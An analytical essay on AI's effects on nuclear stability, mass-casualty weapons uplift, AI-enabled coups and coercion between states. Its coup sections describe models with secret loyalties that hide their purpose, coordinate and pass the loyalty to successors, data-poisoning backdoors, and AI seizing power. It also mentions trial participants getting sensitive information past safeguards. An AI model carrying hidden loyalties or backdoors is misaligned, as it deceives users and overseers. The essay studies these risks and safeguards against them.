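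Pimpale expects a country to need two to five years to achieve primacy once it has a sufficient lead in AI. He thinks the leader could develop answers to countermeasures faster than the rival could invent them. This is plausible for software, but less so when the leader has to deploy satellites, which takes years, and the rival can respond by covering a road with fabric. The Cold War is a partial precedent. The US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for long periods, but Winter-Levy thinks it never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union, which also had silos and, later, mobile missiles.

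### How fear changes nuclear forces

A state can change its forces because it believes its weapons are vulnerable, even without proof. If it wants *m* missiles to survive an attack and believes that each has a probability *p* of being destroyed, it needs *m*/(1 − *p*) missiles. To keep 20, it needs 200 if it thinks the attacker would destroy 90 percent, 400 at 95 percent and 2,000 at 99 percent. **A small change in what a state believes about its rival's AI can double the arsenal it thinks it needs.** The rival sees the new missiles and may conclude that they are for attack.

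China's recent build-up shows how quickly a nuclear arsenal can grow. The Pentagon estimates that China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and 600 in 2025. China has also invested in early-warning satellites and radars, and a Chinese military document now allows for launching before enemy warheads land. Pimpale reports that fear of an American first strike was allegedly one reason for this change in launch policy. Most of this happened before AI could have been a major threat to China's forces, so it is evidence about fear of a disarming strike in general rather than fear of AI.

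Launching sooner protects missiles in silos but leaves less time to discover a mistake. Around 1980, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the US national security adviser, learned from a phone call in the night that hundreds of missiles were reportedly on their way. A minute before he planned to call the president, he learned from another call that it was a false alarm. If ten such alarms reached leaders over several decades, and each had a 1 percent chance of causing a launch, the total risk would be about 10 percent. If shorter deadlines raised the chance to 5 percent per alarm, the total would be 40 percent.

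Other precautions carry similar risks. A government that fears an attack on its leaders may give more officers the authority to launch, or build a system that fires automatically unless someone repeatedly stops it. Goldstein and Salib warn that such measures would greatly increase the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. Winter-Levy adds that smaller changes, such as driving mobile launchers faster or communicating with them less often, make accidents more likely even if they make the launchers harder to find.

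Fearon thinks these dangers are more likely to matter in a crisis than in a planned attack during peacetime. Each side may fear that the other is about to strike and that it could lose its weapons if it waits. A state that expects to become vulnerable later might also consider attacking its rival's AI programme first. Even if the leading state does not intend to launch a disarming strike, its promise not to would be hard to verify if the capability were software inside an intelligence agency.

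AI-assisted hacking could make the problem worse by weakening trust in warning systems. Pimpale doubts that an attacker could take over these systems, but thinks one might confuse them or reduce confidence in their reports. A state that had moved to launch on warning would then rely more heavily on sensors it trusted less. If its screens went blank during a crisis, its leaders would have about ten minutes to decide whether the cause was a fault or the start of an attack.

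## Small groups and mass-casualty weapons

Nuclear retaliation can deter a state because the state has cities and leaders that its victim can find. A dozen people with a biological or chemical weapon may offer no such target. They are too weak to conquer anything, but they could kill many people if they stay hidden long enough. This reverses the usual asymmetry between strong and weak, because the stronger side has far more to lose.

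Threats of punishment work badly against such attackers. Someone who expects to stay anonymous has little to fear, and someone who wants to die, or thinks the world is about to end, may not care. Groups with political demands are easier to deter, because they have to reveal something about themselves to bargain and often have supporters they don't want to lose. A society can also deter attackers by making success look unlikely, for example with vaccines and early detection, which may work even on people willing to die for a successful attack.

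### Information and physical work

To cause mass casualties, a group has to know what to make, plan the work and solve problems as they come up. These tasks depend mostly on information, so AI can help with them directly. The group also has to obtain materials, handle them skillfully, test the product and deliver it to many people. Advice can make this physical work easier, but someone still has to do it without poisoning themselves or attracting attention.

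If a group had a 50 percent chance of getting through each of these seven stages, it would succeed about 0.8 percent of the time. If AI guaranteed success at the knowledge, planning and troubleshooting stages and changed nothing else, the group would succeed about 6 percent of the time. **The physical stages would still stop most attempts, but success would be eight times as likely.** AI's inability to do the laboratory work is therefore not very reassuring by itself.

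### Why Aum Shinrikyo fell short

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had far more money and staff than most groups. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that it had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, controlled about two dozen properties and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, eventually decided that his followers should hasten the apocalypse.

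The cult seriously tried to make two biological agents in the early 1990s and appears to have harmed nobody with either. Bleek thinks it most likely never obtained a dangerous strain. Even with one, it would probably have failed because its production and delivery methods were so crude. It had more success with chemical weapons. In March 1995 members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. The attack was terrible but fell far short of an apocalypse. Zanders (2016), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, puts the toll at 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured.

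Richard Danzig, who led the main study of the cult's weapons work, said in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a trained chemist can follow a recipe. But a chemical weapon does not spread from person to person, so the number of victims depends on how much the attackers can make and deliver, whereas a contagious disease might need only one successful release.

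AI might not have saved Aum's biological programme. A good model could have told the cult that its product was probably harmless, but the cult already had evidence of this. Mice exposed to one of the products showed no ill effects, and a member who reportedly fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned showed no signs of illness. The cult sprayed it from trucks anyway. Aum lacked judgement as well as knowledge, and a group that ignores its own test results might also ignore a chatbot, though a more careful group might heed its advice.

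Aum's behaviour also suggests that the risk of being stopped can deter even apocalyptic attackers who may not fear death. Bleek reports that the group avoided legitimate suppliers, presumably because it feared that investigators could trace an attack back to it. In 1990, after police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, it expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. However, the police later missed a chance to stop the group. Neighbours complained about a foul smell from one release and officers took samples, but nobody tested the samples until after the attack on the underground.

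### How many people might try

The number of attempts depends on how many people could make such a weapon and how many of those want to. If *N* people are capable and each has a yearly chance *r* of trying, the average number of attempts a year is *Nr*. Suppose *r* is one in a million:

| Capable people | Average rate of attempts | Chance of at least one attempt in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | One in 1,000 years | 1% |
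| 10,000 | One in 100 years | 10% |
| 100,000 | One in 10 years | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | One a year | More than 99.9% |

A society could therefore go from almost no attempts to one a year without anyone becoming more violent. Most attempts might still fail. If *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, the number of successful attacks is *Nrs*. AI could raise both *N* and *s*. If it made ten times as many people capable and each attempt twice as likely to succeed, there would be 20 times as many successful attacks.

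Nobody knows the value of *r*. Bleek counted only two known non-state efforts to make and spread airborne biological weapons or anthrax: Aum's, and the anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001. Two efforts in about 20 years would fit a rate of one in a million a year if 100,000 people had been capable for that whole period. But the 100,000 is also a guess, and Aum turned out not to be capable. People who become capable through AI may also differ from those who are capable now. Someone who has spent ten years becoming a microbiologist has a career to lose and colleagues who might notice a change in behaviour, while someone who relies on a model may have neither.

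Past predictions that failed are a reason to be cautious about high estimates. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that, in the years around Aum's attacks, several senior American public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. The anthrax letters killed five people, but no attack on the predicted scale followed. This suggests that the forecasters overestimated *r* or *s*, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if *N* grew a hundredfold.

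### The laboratory trial

The best public evidence on whether AI helps beginners with physical work comes from a randomised trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots), and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a laboratory without human guidance. Their tasks used a harmless virus to model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

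The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI reducing success by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

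The trial had only nine successes, too few to support firm conclusions. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. They later calculated that, given the actual success rate without AI, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures suggest a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it. Sixty-nine percent of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells, against 55 percent of those without it. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped a little, and it looks unlikely that it made success much more than 2.6 times as likely for those models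 and users.

Part of the problem was that beginners could not tell good advice from bad. The models often made mistakes on the task of analysing genetic sequences. Forty percent of participants with AI access never showed the AI a photograph of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. One of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), notes that such a trial measures people's skill at using a model as well as what the model can do, so it may underestimate what practised users could achieve. But the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

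Participants in the trial started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks, so by late 2026 the result provided little evidence about the best models. It may be better evidence about the models anyone could run without safeguards by early 2026, because the trial's models had their safety filters switched off and the open-weight Kimi K2.5 had nearly caught up with GPT-5 by then.

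Forecasters had expected a much larger effect. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including virologists, biosecurity experts and people with a record of accurate forecasts. The median forecast was that 27 percent of the people with AI would complete the core tasks. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median of 40 percent. After respondents learned the result, their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. That estimate covers laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and counts only outbreaks that cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.

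### Trials on paper and on computers

AI helps much more with work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners difficult biology questions and computer tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken without AI. The models alone often did better than beginners using them. Almost 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

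These results fit with the laboratory trial if AI mainly improves the information stages. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, draws a similar distinction between information and physical work. It adds that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and check the answers. If so, a trial of beginners could miss the people whom AI helps most. The review also reports that AI agents outperformed the median expert on some laboratory-automation tasks, so AI may also come to help with physical work.

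The largest newer trial tested attack planning. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) collected plans from 527 non-experts. Some participants used an unreleased model from the start, some used only a search engine, and some planned without the model and then revised their plans with it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved AI.

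The researchers confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69 percent of the chemical cases and 19 percent of the biological ones, but expert-level instruction may not add much to what people can already find online. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the ratings are informed guesses about what would happen.

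The rule for a material improvement was also strict. The improvement had to be statistically significant and cover at least a tenth of the rating scale, both for people who used the model from the start and for people who used it to revise a plan. For a probability, this means ten percentage points. The experts' lowest average estimate of the chance that a biological plan made with AI would cause mass casualties was 2.6 percent. On that rating, the improvement could not have counted as material even if plans made without the model had scored zero. Even a fivefold increase in risk, from 0.5 to 2.6 percent, would not have counted. Other ratings, such as accuracy, left more room for improvement, but **the trial's finding of "no material uplift" does not rule out an important increase in risk**.

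Most of the authors did this work at Amazon, which was deciding whether to release the model. They report that the model no longer exceeded their thresholds after they added safeguards. Such safeguards would not protect anyone if an open-weight model had the same abilities.

### The developers' own thresholds

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to obtain and use a known kind of weapon with potentially catastrophic effects. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team needs to develop a new kind.

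Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The CB-1 classification is a precaution, because Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident about it. Anthropic considers the risk of catastrophe from this kind of misuse "low but still not negligible" with its safeguards in place. It also applied Opus 5's chemical and biological protections to the later Claude Sonnet 5.5.

OpenAI has used similar reasoning. In July 2025 it began treating its ChatGPT agent as High in biology, a level for models that could meaningfully help beginners create known threats. It said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but activated the safeguards anyway. Because the rating reflects a risk OpenAI could not rule out, it is not a measurement of uplift like those from the trials.

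The higher threshold is harder to interpret, partly because Anthropic has reworded it. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version covered models that could help moderately resourced teams that had expert support. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new wording looks harder to meet, because a model could help such a team a great deal without replacing a world-leading specialist. The difference may matter in practice, since Anthropic decided in June 2026 that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2 but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

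Both companies write their own thresholds, run most of the tests and decide what the results mean. Outsiders can check only what the companies publish. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer, examined Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 stays below the CB-2 threshold and noted that the conclusion depends on labour-intensive tests with people. The reviewers knew of no automated test for this threshold newer than one Anthropic introduced in May 2026. A company that finds a model dangerous faces extra costs and delays, which gives it a reason to prefer a reassuring answer, though companies have still given some models precautionary ratings.

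### How state programmes differ

A state can hire the specialists a small group lacks, and it has laboratories, test sites and military means of delivery. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Such a state has little use for a chatbot that explains basic methods. It would gain more from a model that designs new weapons, or from one that lets a few dozen people do the work of thousands, which would make the programme easier to hide from inspectors.

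States also have more reason to hold back. A contagious disease could spread to the attacker's own population, and the victim could retaliate if it identified the attacker. The base-rate model therefore fits states poorly. There are only about 200 states, and whether one builds such a weapon depends on its rivals, treaties and leaders rather than on a small random chance. Even a careful state can have an accident. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people.

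### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In 2019 Nick Bostrom generalised the worry about small groups into the *vulnerable world hypothesis*, according to which continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation almost certain unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population. In the default condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone condemns, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that a few would cause destruction even at great cost to themselves.

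Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear weapon from common materials. If one in a million of the world's eight billion people tried each year, there would be 8,000 attempts, and civilisation could not survive for long. Physics happens to make nuclear weapons difficult to build, but nobody knew that before scientists had done the research. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis also covers devastation caused by states, for example when a technology makes it safe to strike first.

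If a single person could destroy a city, governments would have to stop nearly every attempt in advance. Bostrom describes one way of doing this, in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and officials step in when software detects something suspicious. He thinks stabilising a vulnerable world would require far more preventive policing and global governance than exist today, though he does not claim that the world is vulnerable.

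The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, bombs, germs or computers. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias, he writes that he has yet to see any data series showing such a trend. He also warns against basing policy on extreme and very unlikely cases. The lack of a trend is a good reply to people who say that the world is already becoming more vulnerable, but a weaker reply to Bostrom, because one discovery could change the situation without any earlier trend. That possibility also makes Bostrom's hypothesis very hard to test.

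Surveillance would also produce many false alarms. Suppose a million people are capable of an attack and one of them attempts it each year. A system that catches 99 percent of attackers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would accuse about 10,000 innocent people for each attacker. If AI made almost everyone capable, governments would have to monitor the world's whole population, and the same error rate would produce 80 million false accusations a year. Some of those accused might become more hostile to society, which would raise *r*.

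Governments could instead control the few things that every attacker needs, such as dangerous materials or models without safeguards. This would intrude much less on ordinary life than monitoring everyone, but it works only if attackers need something rare, and Bostrom's worst case is a weapon that can be made without anything rare. Monitoring everyone would also create a new danger, because whoever controlled the system could use it to find and stop political opponents as easily as terrorists.

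## How a small group could use AI to take power inside a state

A *coup* is an illegal seizure of power by people inside the state. In a *self-coup*, a leader already in office overrides the legal limits on the office. Both usually need help from many people who had no part in the planning, and any of them can refuse. Someone who could watch every citizen would still need police to make arrests, soldiers to control the streets and technicians to keep the networks running.

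On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the opposition-controlled National Assembly. According to The Dong-Ilbo's *Court rejects Yoon’s martial law claim* (2026), a court later found that he had told a commander to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out. But The Boston Globe's *How S. Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader* describes how the troops hesitated when citizens blocked them with bare hands. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Separation of Powers Defeats Imperial Presidency in South Korea* reports that 190 lawmakers, 18 of them from Yoon's own party, reached the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon lifted it at 4:30 a.m., about six hours after declaring it.

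South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol's attempt to impose martial law in 2024 failed partly because soldiers and police carried out his illegal orders half-heartedly, and some actively resisted. Parliament's vote to lift martial law was not enough on its own. I-CONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* points out that in 1952 a South Korean president ignored a similar vote.

### Why soldiers back the side they expect to win

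The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 for his book *Seizing Power* (2014). Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains his view that a coup is a *coordination game*, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing and so has to guess what that will be. Singh rejects the idea that coups are battles won by the stronger side or elections won by the more popular one.

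Suppose an officer who joins a failed coup suffers a loss *c*, and one who opposes a successful coup suffers a loss *d*. If the officer thinks the coup will succeed with probability *q*, joining has an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*c* and opposing has an expected loss of *qd*. Joining is safer when *q* is greater than *c*/(*c* + *d*). That threshold is 50 percent if the two losses are equal, and 75 percent if joining a failed coup is three times as bad as opposing a successful one. Prison sentences raise *c*. In September 2026 a Seoul court sentenced five former commanders to between nine and 18 years for their parts in Yoon's attempt, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026).

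Singh's theory explains how a stronger side can lose. In the Soviet coup of 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but the supporters spread claims that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. Orbach (2017) recounts in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* that the plotters became almost certain their troops would disobey and cancelled the attack on parliament at the last moment.

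Sutton's (2016) review of Singh's book, *Seizing Power*, notes that the book's statistics rest on only two patterns. One is that coups led by senior officers succeed more often, but senior officers also command more soldiers, which could explain their success. Orbach objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and that beliefs can matter more than Singh allows. Japan's army turned against the rebels of 1936 once the emperor, whom even the rebels considered divine, ordered it to put them down. In Turkey in 2016, plotters captured television stations, as Singh would have advised, but the president reached the public through an aide's iPhone and crowds surrounded the tanks. All these accounts agree that a coup can fail because people with weapons choose not to use them.

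The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* counts 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts between 1945 and early 2026, a success rate of 54 percent. But Timoneda, using a different dataset, reports that nearly three-quarters of attempts took place in dictatorships, so the average is weak evidence of how likely a coup would be to succeed in an established democracy.

### What changes when machines fill the posts

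Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI more broadly capable than people could remove the need for human cooperation in a coup. Nobody has yet seized a state this way, so the evidence is limited to argument and analogy with past coups.

The check weakens long before machines replace everyone. Suppose plotters need a share *s* of the important posts to obey them, and AI loyal to them fills a share *a*. They then need the obedience of (*s* − *a*)/(1 − *a*) of the people in the remaining posts. If *s* is 60 percent:

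| Share of posts filled by loyal AI | Share of the remaining people who must obey |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 33% |
| 60% | None |

If Singh is right, the real decline would be steeper. Officers who know that two-fifths of the posts will obey automatically have more reason to expect the coup to succeed, and therefore to join it. **A loyal AI workforce would help plotters both by doing the work and by persuading the remaining people that resistance is hopeless.**

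Machines could also make a coup bloodier. In *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, a review of Naunihal Singh's book in The Strategy Bridge, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz explains his finding that coups rarely kill many people because officers won't sacrifice their soldiers for a lost cause. A commander whose force consists of drones has less reason to give up.

### Three routes to a seizure

A leader could use a loyal AI workforce to take power only if the government had already given AI the jobs that matter in a crisis, such as guarding buildings, issuing orders and running communications, and let one person control its instructions. That person could then order the arrest of opponents without asking anyone who might object. A leader might reach this position gradually, because each replacement of people with AI can be defended as a way to save money or respond faster.

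War could speed this up. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) hypothesizes that governments in smaller conflicts may want to use AI for administrative, intelligence and coordination jobs, and that replacing people in these jobs could reduce oversight. The paper adds that AI might also improve record-keeping and reduce corruption in fragile states.

This route fails if people keep the important posts, if the systems refuse illegal orders, or if several officials must approve a change to their instructions. It is also slow, because armed forces take years to buy and absorb new equipment, and a legislature can object in each budget during that time. But a seizure might not need a large force. Plotters have often needed only a few units in the capital, as long as the rest of the army stayed in barracks.

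**Secret loyalties.** A model has a *secret loyalty* if it serves someone's interests without its users knowing. To create one, a plotter needs access to the model's training, and the loyalty has to survive testing. If a government then installs the model in its own systems, perhaps in military robots, the model could act for the plotter during an attempt to take power. If the model also helps train its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to them.

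Simpler versions are already possible. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that a model shows only in response to a particular trigger. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to create one in models of several sizes. It also describes another attack in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned training data even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

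A model with a secret loyalty powerful enough for a coup would have to do much more than respond to a trigger phrase. It would have to recognise its opportunity, coordinate with other copies and hide its purpose for months. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the intelligence, awareness of their situation and ability to act independently that this would take, but think models may develop them in the near future. A backdoor that makes a drone ignore certain vehicles is more realistic, and could still help a plotter who already had troops. Plotters also can't rehearse on the real target, and one employee who finds the loyalty could expose everyone involved.

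**Exclusive access.** A few officials or executives might have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons, planning or persuasion. They could use it to gather money, secrets and allies until they were strong enough to take control. Unlike a loyal workforce, the AI wouldn't need to hold government posts, so outsiders might not know it existed.

This route depends on how large the lead is and how long it lasts. As with missile defence, a plan that takes years would outlast a lead of four to eight months, so the plotters would have to use their model very quickly or keep improving it in secret. Even excellent advice from the model would not give them command of anything. It might identify which general to approach, but the general could still report them.

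Plotters could use AI to influence the guessing that Singh describes, for example by forging messages in which dozens of commanders appear to join the coup. The government could forge messages too, and officers who expect forgeries may ignore both sides' messages and telephone someone they know. AI might therefore prolong the confusion instead of settling it for one side. If the army stays in barracks while officers work out what is true, that could be enough for plotters who need to seize only a few buildings.

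All three routes require the plotter to trust the AI. A comment under the online version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who replaces people with AI can't easily use people to control the AI afterwards. The coup might then put the AI in power instead of the plotter. This risk ought to discourage careful plotters, but a reckless one could still go ahead.

### Presidents, officers and company executives

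| | Head of government | Military faction | Company leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already has | Legal authority, command of the forces | Weapons, trained units | The best models, skilled staff |
| Lacks | Control over how models are trained | Legal authority, usually the best models | Territory, force, legitimacy |
| Most useful route | Loyal AI workforce | Loyal AI in its own units | Hidden loyalties, exclusive access |
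| Who could stop it | Legislature, courts, officials | Other units, the government | Police, regulators, its own staff |

A head of government seems best placed to take power this way, because many people obey an order from the top before they ask whether it is legal. South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol got troops as far as the Assembly building, and ten armed soldiers into an election office, without having to defeat anyone first. He failed when he needed them to use force against people who refused to move. An AI force that followed his orders would have done so.

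A military faction that tries to seize power could be stopped by the rest of the army. AI helps it most if its own units receive autonomous weapons before others do, or if it controls software that the other units use. However, seizing a few buildings doesn't give it access to the tax system or the loyalty of provincial governors. It would also need AI that could run the tax system and provincial governments, or officials who cooperated because they believed the takeover had succeeded.

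A company's leaders start without the powers of a government. They control no territory, nobody has a duty to obey them, and the police can arrest them. Their data centres are large and depend on electricity that a government can cut off. The US government showed its authority over AI companies by restricting them in June 2026. A company that openly challenged a functioning state would therefore probably lose within days, however good its models were.

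An AI company's advantages over a government are greatest when nobody knows that the two are in a contest. The company may have a better model than any it sells. It also employs many of the people who could tell whether a model is safe, so the government may have to rely on its word. Banerjee and Aarne warn that senior executives can often override security controls and influence the reviews meant to catch them. They cite a survey in which 64 percent of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. Most of that use could probably stop without shutting down an agency, but a company whose models ran military networks or wrote most of the government's software would have much more leverage.

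Company staff, like soldiers, are a check on such a group. Engineers can refuse to build a secret loyalty into a model, or report it to the press. This check also weakens as AI does more of the research, because fewer people need to know what a model is being trained to do. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of the work there in August 2026, which suggests that people still see most of what happens at the company, although a plotter would need to hide only a small part of it.

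The most dangerous plotters might be a president and the chief executive of an AI company working together. The president would have legal authority and troops, and the chief executive would have the model and the people who understand it. With the president involved, the police and regulators could also no longer stop the company.

### Would anything stop it?

Concentrated power is not enough for a permanent takeover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that any account of such a takeover must also explain why the several available ways of correcting the problem fail.

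Physical force still needs people, because drones need refuelling and repair. This is a good reason to doubt that a small group could govern a country for years with today's machines, but a weaker one to doubt that it could seize power. The crisis in Seoul lasted six hours, and a drone fleet can operate that long without mechanics if charged replacements are ready. Repair crews could still go on strike the next morning, when they would have to decide whether the new rulers were likely to last.

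Power is also spread among many agencies. A plotter who controls the army's AI may not control the police, the central bank or the regional governments. If each of five independent agencies had a 30 percent chance of blocking a seizure, the plotter would have only a 17 percent chance of getting past all five. But if the agencies all used the same compromised model, they could all fail to block it at once.

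Rival models would help defenders find hidden loyalties, expose forgeries and protect networks. These models could be slightly less capable than the plotter's, because checking a suspicious order is often easier than planning a coup. But defenders must install them and learn to trust them beforehand, because a parliament can't evaluate a new supplier during a coup.

Courts react slowly. According to Just Security, South Korea's Assembly voted within two and a half hours, but the Constitutional Court removed Yoon only after four months, and a criminal court convicted him after more than 14. He received a life sentence (Los Angeles Times, *Former South Korean president receives life sentence for imposing martial law*, 2026). The courts could remove and convict him because the seizure had already failed. Before a seizure, courts help mainly by making officers fear prison, but the threat of prison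 does not deter a machine.

Public protest seems to matter more than Singh thought. Crowds helped to defeat the Turkish coup, and South Korea's parliament impeached Yoon on its second attempt, after mass demonstrations. But protests work partly because soldiers are reluctant to hurt the protesters. Against machines that would attack when ordered to, protesters would have to rely on strikes, or on the plotter's unwillingness to give that order.

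These objections make a sudden seizure of power by a company or small faction look unlikely with the AI of late 2026. They are less reassuring about an elected leader who replaces officials slowly and legally, because no single step gives the courts or the public a clear moment to react.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers and governments to set rules against using AI to seize power, and to build systems that follow them. A military AI would then refuse an order to arrest lawmakers. But deciding which orders are illegal is hard. South Korea's constitution allows martial law, and Yoon claimed that he sent the troops to keep order. The court took 1,234 pages to explain why he was guilty, while an AI would have had only minutes to decide whether to obey. An AI that refused too readily could also reject legitimate orders during a real invasion.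 The rules need protection as well, because anyone able to retrain the system could remove them.

They also recommend buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. **This makes a complete takeover less likely but a partial compromise more likely.** Suppose each supplier has an independent 5 percent chance of being secretly compromised by a plotter. If one supplier provides all the systems, the plotter has a 5 percent chance of controlling them all. If three suppliers provide equal shares, the plotter's chance of controlling a majority falls to 0.7 percent, but the chance that at least one supplier is compromised rises to 14 percent. The government also has to pay for three sets of security checks, and some agencies have to use a model that is not the best.

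Sharing the most capable models with legislators, courts and outside auditors would reduce the advantage a small group gets from exclusive access. It would also give spies more places to steal the models from. A country that fears a foreign rival may therefore resist sharing them, even though sharing would help protect it from its own leaders.

Banerjee and Aarne propose guarding against hidden loyalties with tamper-proof records of who changed a model, audits of its training data, tests of the finished model and monitoring while it is in use. A digital fingerprint can show that the installed model is the one the testers examined, but this doesn't help if the model already had a hidden loyalty when they tested it. Banerjee and Aarne consider all these methods seriously underdeveloped. Auditors would need access to a company's most valuable secrets, and the checks could delay its research.

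Their recommendations to Washington include having intelligence agencies test AI companies' defences by attacking them, and having government bodies write voluntary security standards. These measures make sense against foreign spies and dishonest executives, but they give more inside knowledge to the executive branch, where a self-coup would start. Auditors who answer to the legislature or the courts would be a better check on a president, although they would need security clearances, which the executive branch usually controls.

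A state could also require people to fill some posts even after AI could do the work better, such as the guards at parliament and the officers who release weapons. It would have to pay their wages and accept slower reactions, and in wartime perhaps more deaths. Some of the posts would have to be ones that a plotter needed filled in the first six hours of a coup, and the people in them would need a way to find out what their colleagues elsewhere had decided.

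## How superiority becomes leverage, and why threats can fail

A coup succeeds once the plotters control the state, but a government that wants a concession from a foreign rival needs the rival to agree. The rival weighs the harm it expects from refusing against what it expects to lose by complying, and complying may lead to more demands.

Suppose the target would lose 100 units if the challenger carried out its threat, and thinks the challenger would do so with probability *p*. Meeting the demand would mean losing only 20, but the target also sees a probability *r* that the challenger will return with further demands worth another 100. It should comply if 20 + 100*r* is less than 100*p*.

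| Challenger | *p* | *r* | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of complying | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately strong | 60% | 30% | 60 | 50 | Comply |
| Very strong | 80% | 70% | 80 | 90 | Refuse |

**Extra strength makes a threat easier to believe, but it can also make giving in look more dangerous.**

### Goliath's curse

In *Goliath's Curse* (2010), the political scientist Todd Sechser named a problem that strong states face when they make threats. A target that gives in shows that threats work on it, which matters most when the challenger is strong enough to make more demands later. Resisting may hurt the target now but persuade the challenger to leave it alone next time. A strong state could make giving in more acceptable by demanding less or offering something in return. But it can't know how much the target fears the next demand, so it may offer too little.

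In the autumn of 1939, the Soviet Union demanded land near Leningrad from Finland and offered a larger but less valuable area in exchange. Finland refused, lost the war that followed and gave up more land than Moscow had first asked for, but it stayed independent. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania agreed that autumn to let in Soviet troops, and by August 1940 the Soviet Union had annexed all three.

A lead in AI could make the curse worse if the lead grows between one demand and the next. A rival has little reason to believe a promise to stop after the first concession if the leader will find it much easier to break next year. Some demands also shift the balance of power themselves. If a rival closes its largest data centres under threat, it will be less able to refuse the next demand, whereas cutting a tariff would leave it about as strong as before. This is a *commitment problem*, in which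 a peaceful deal fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it.

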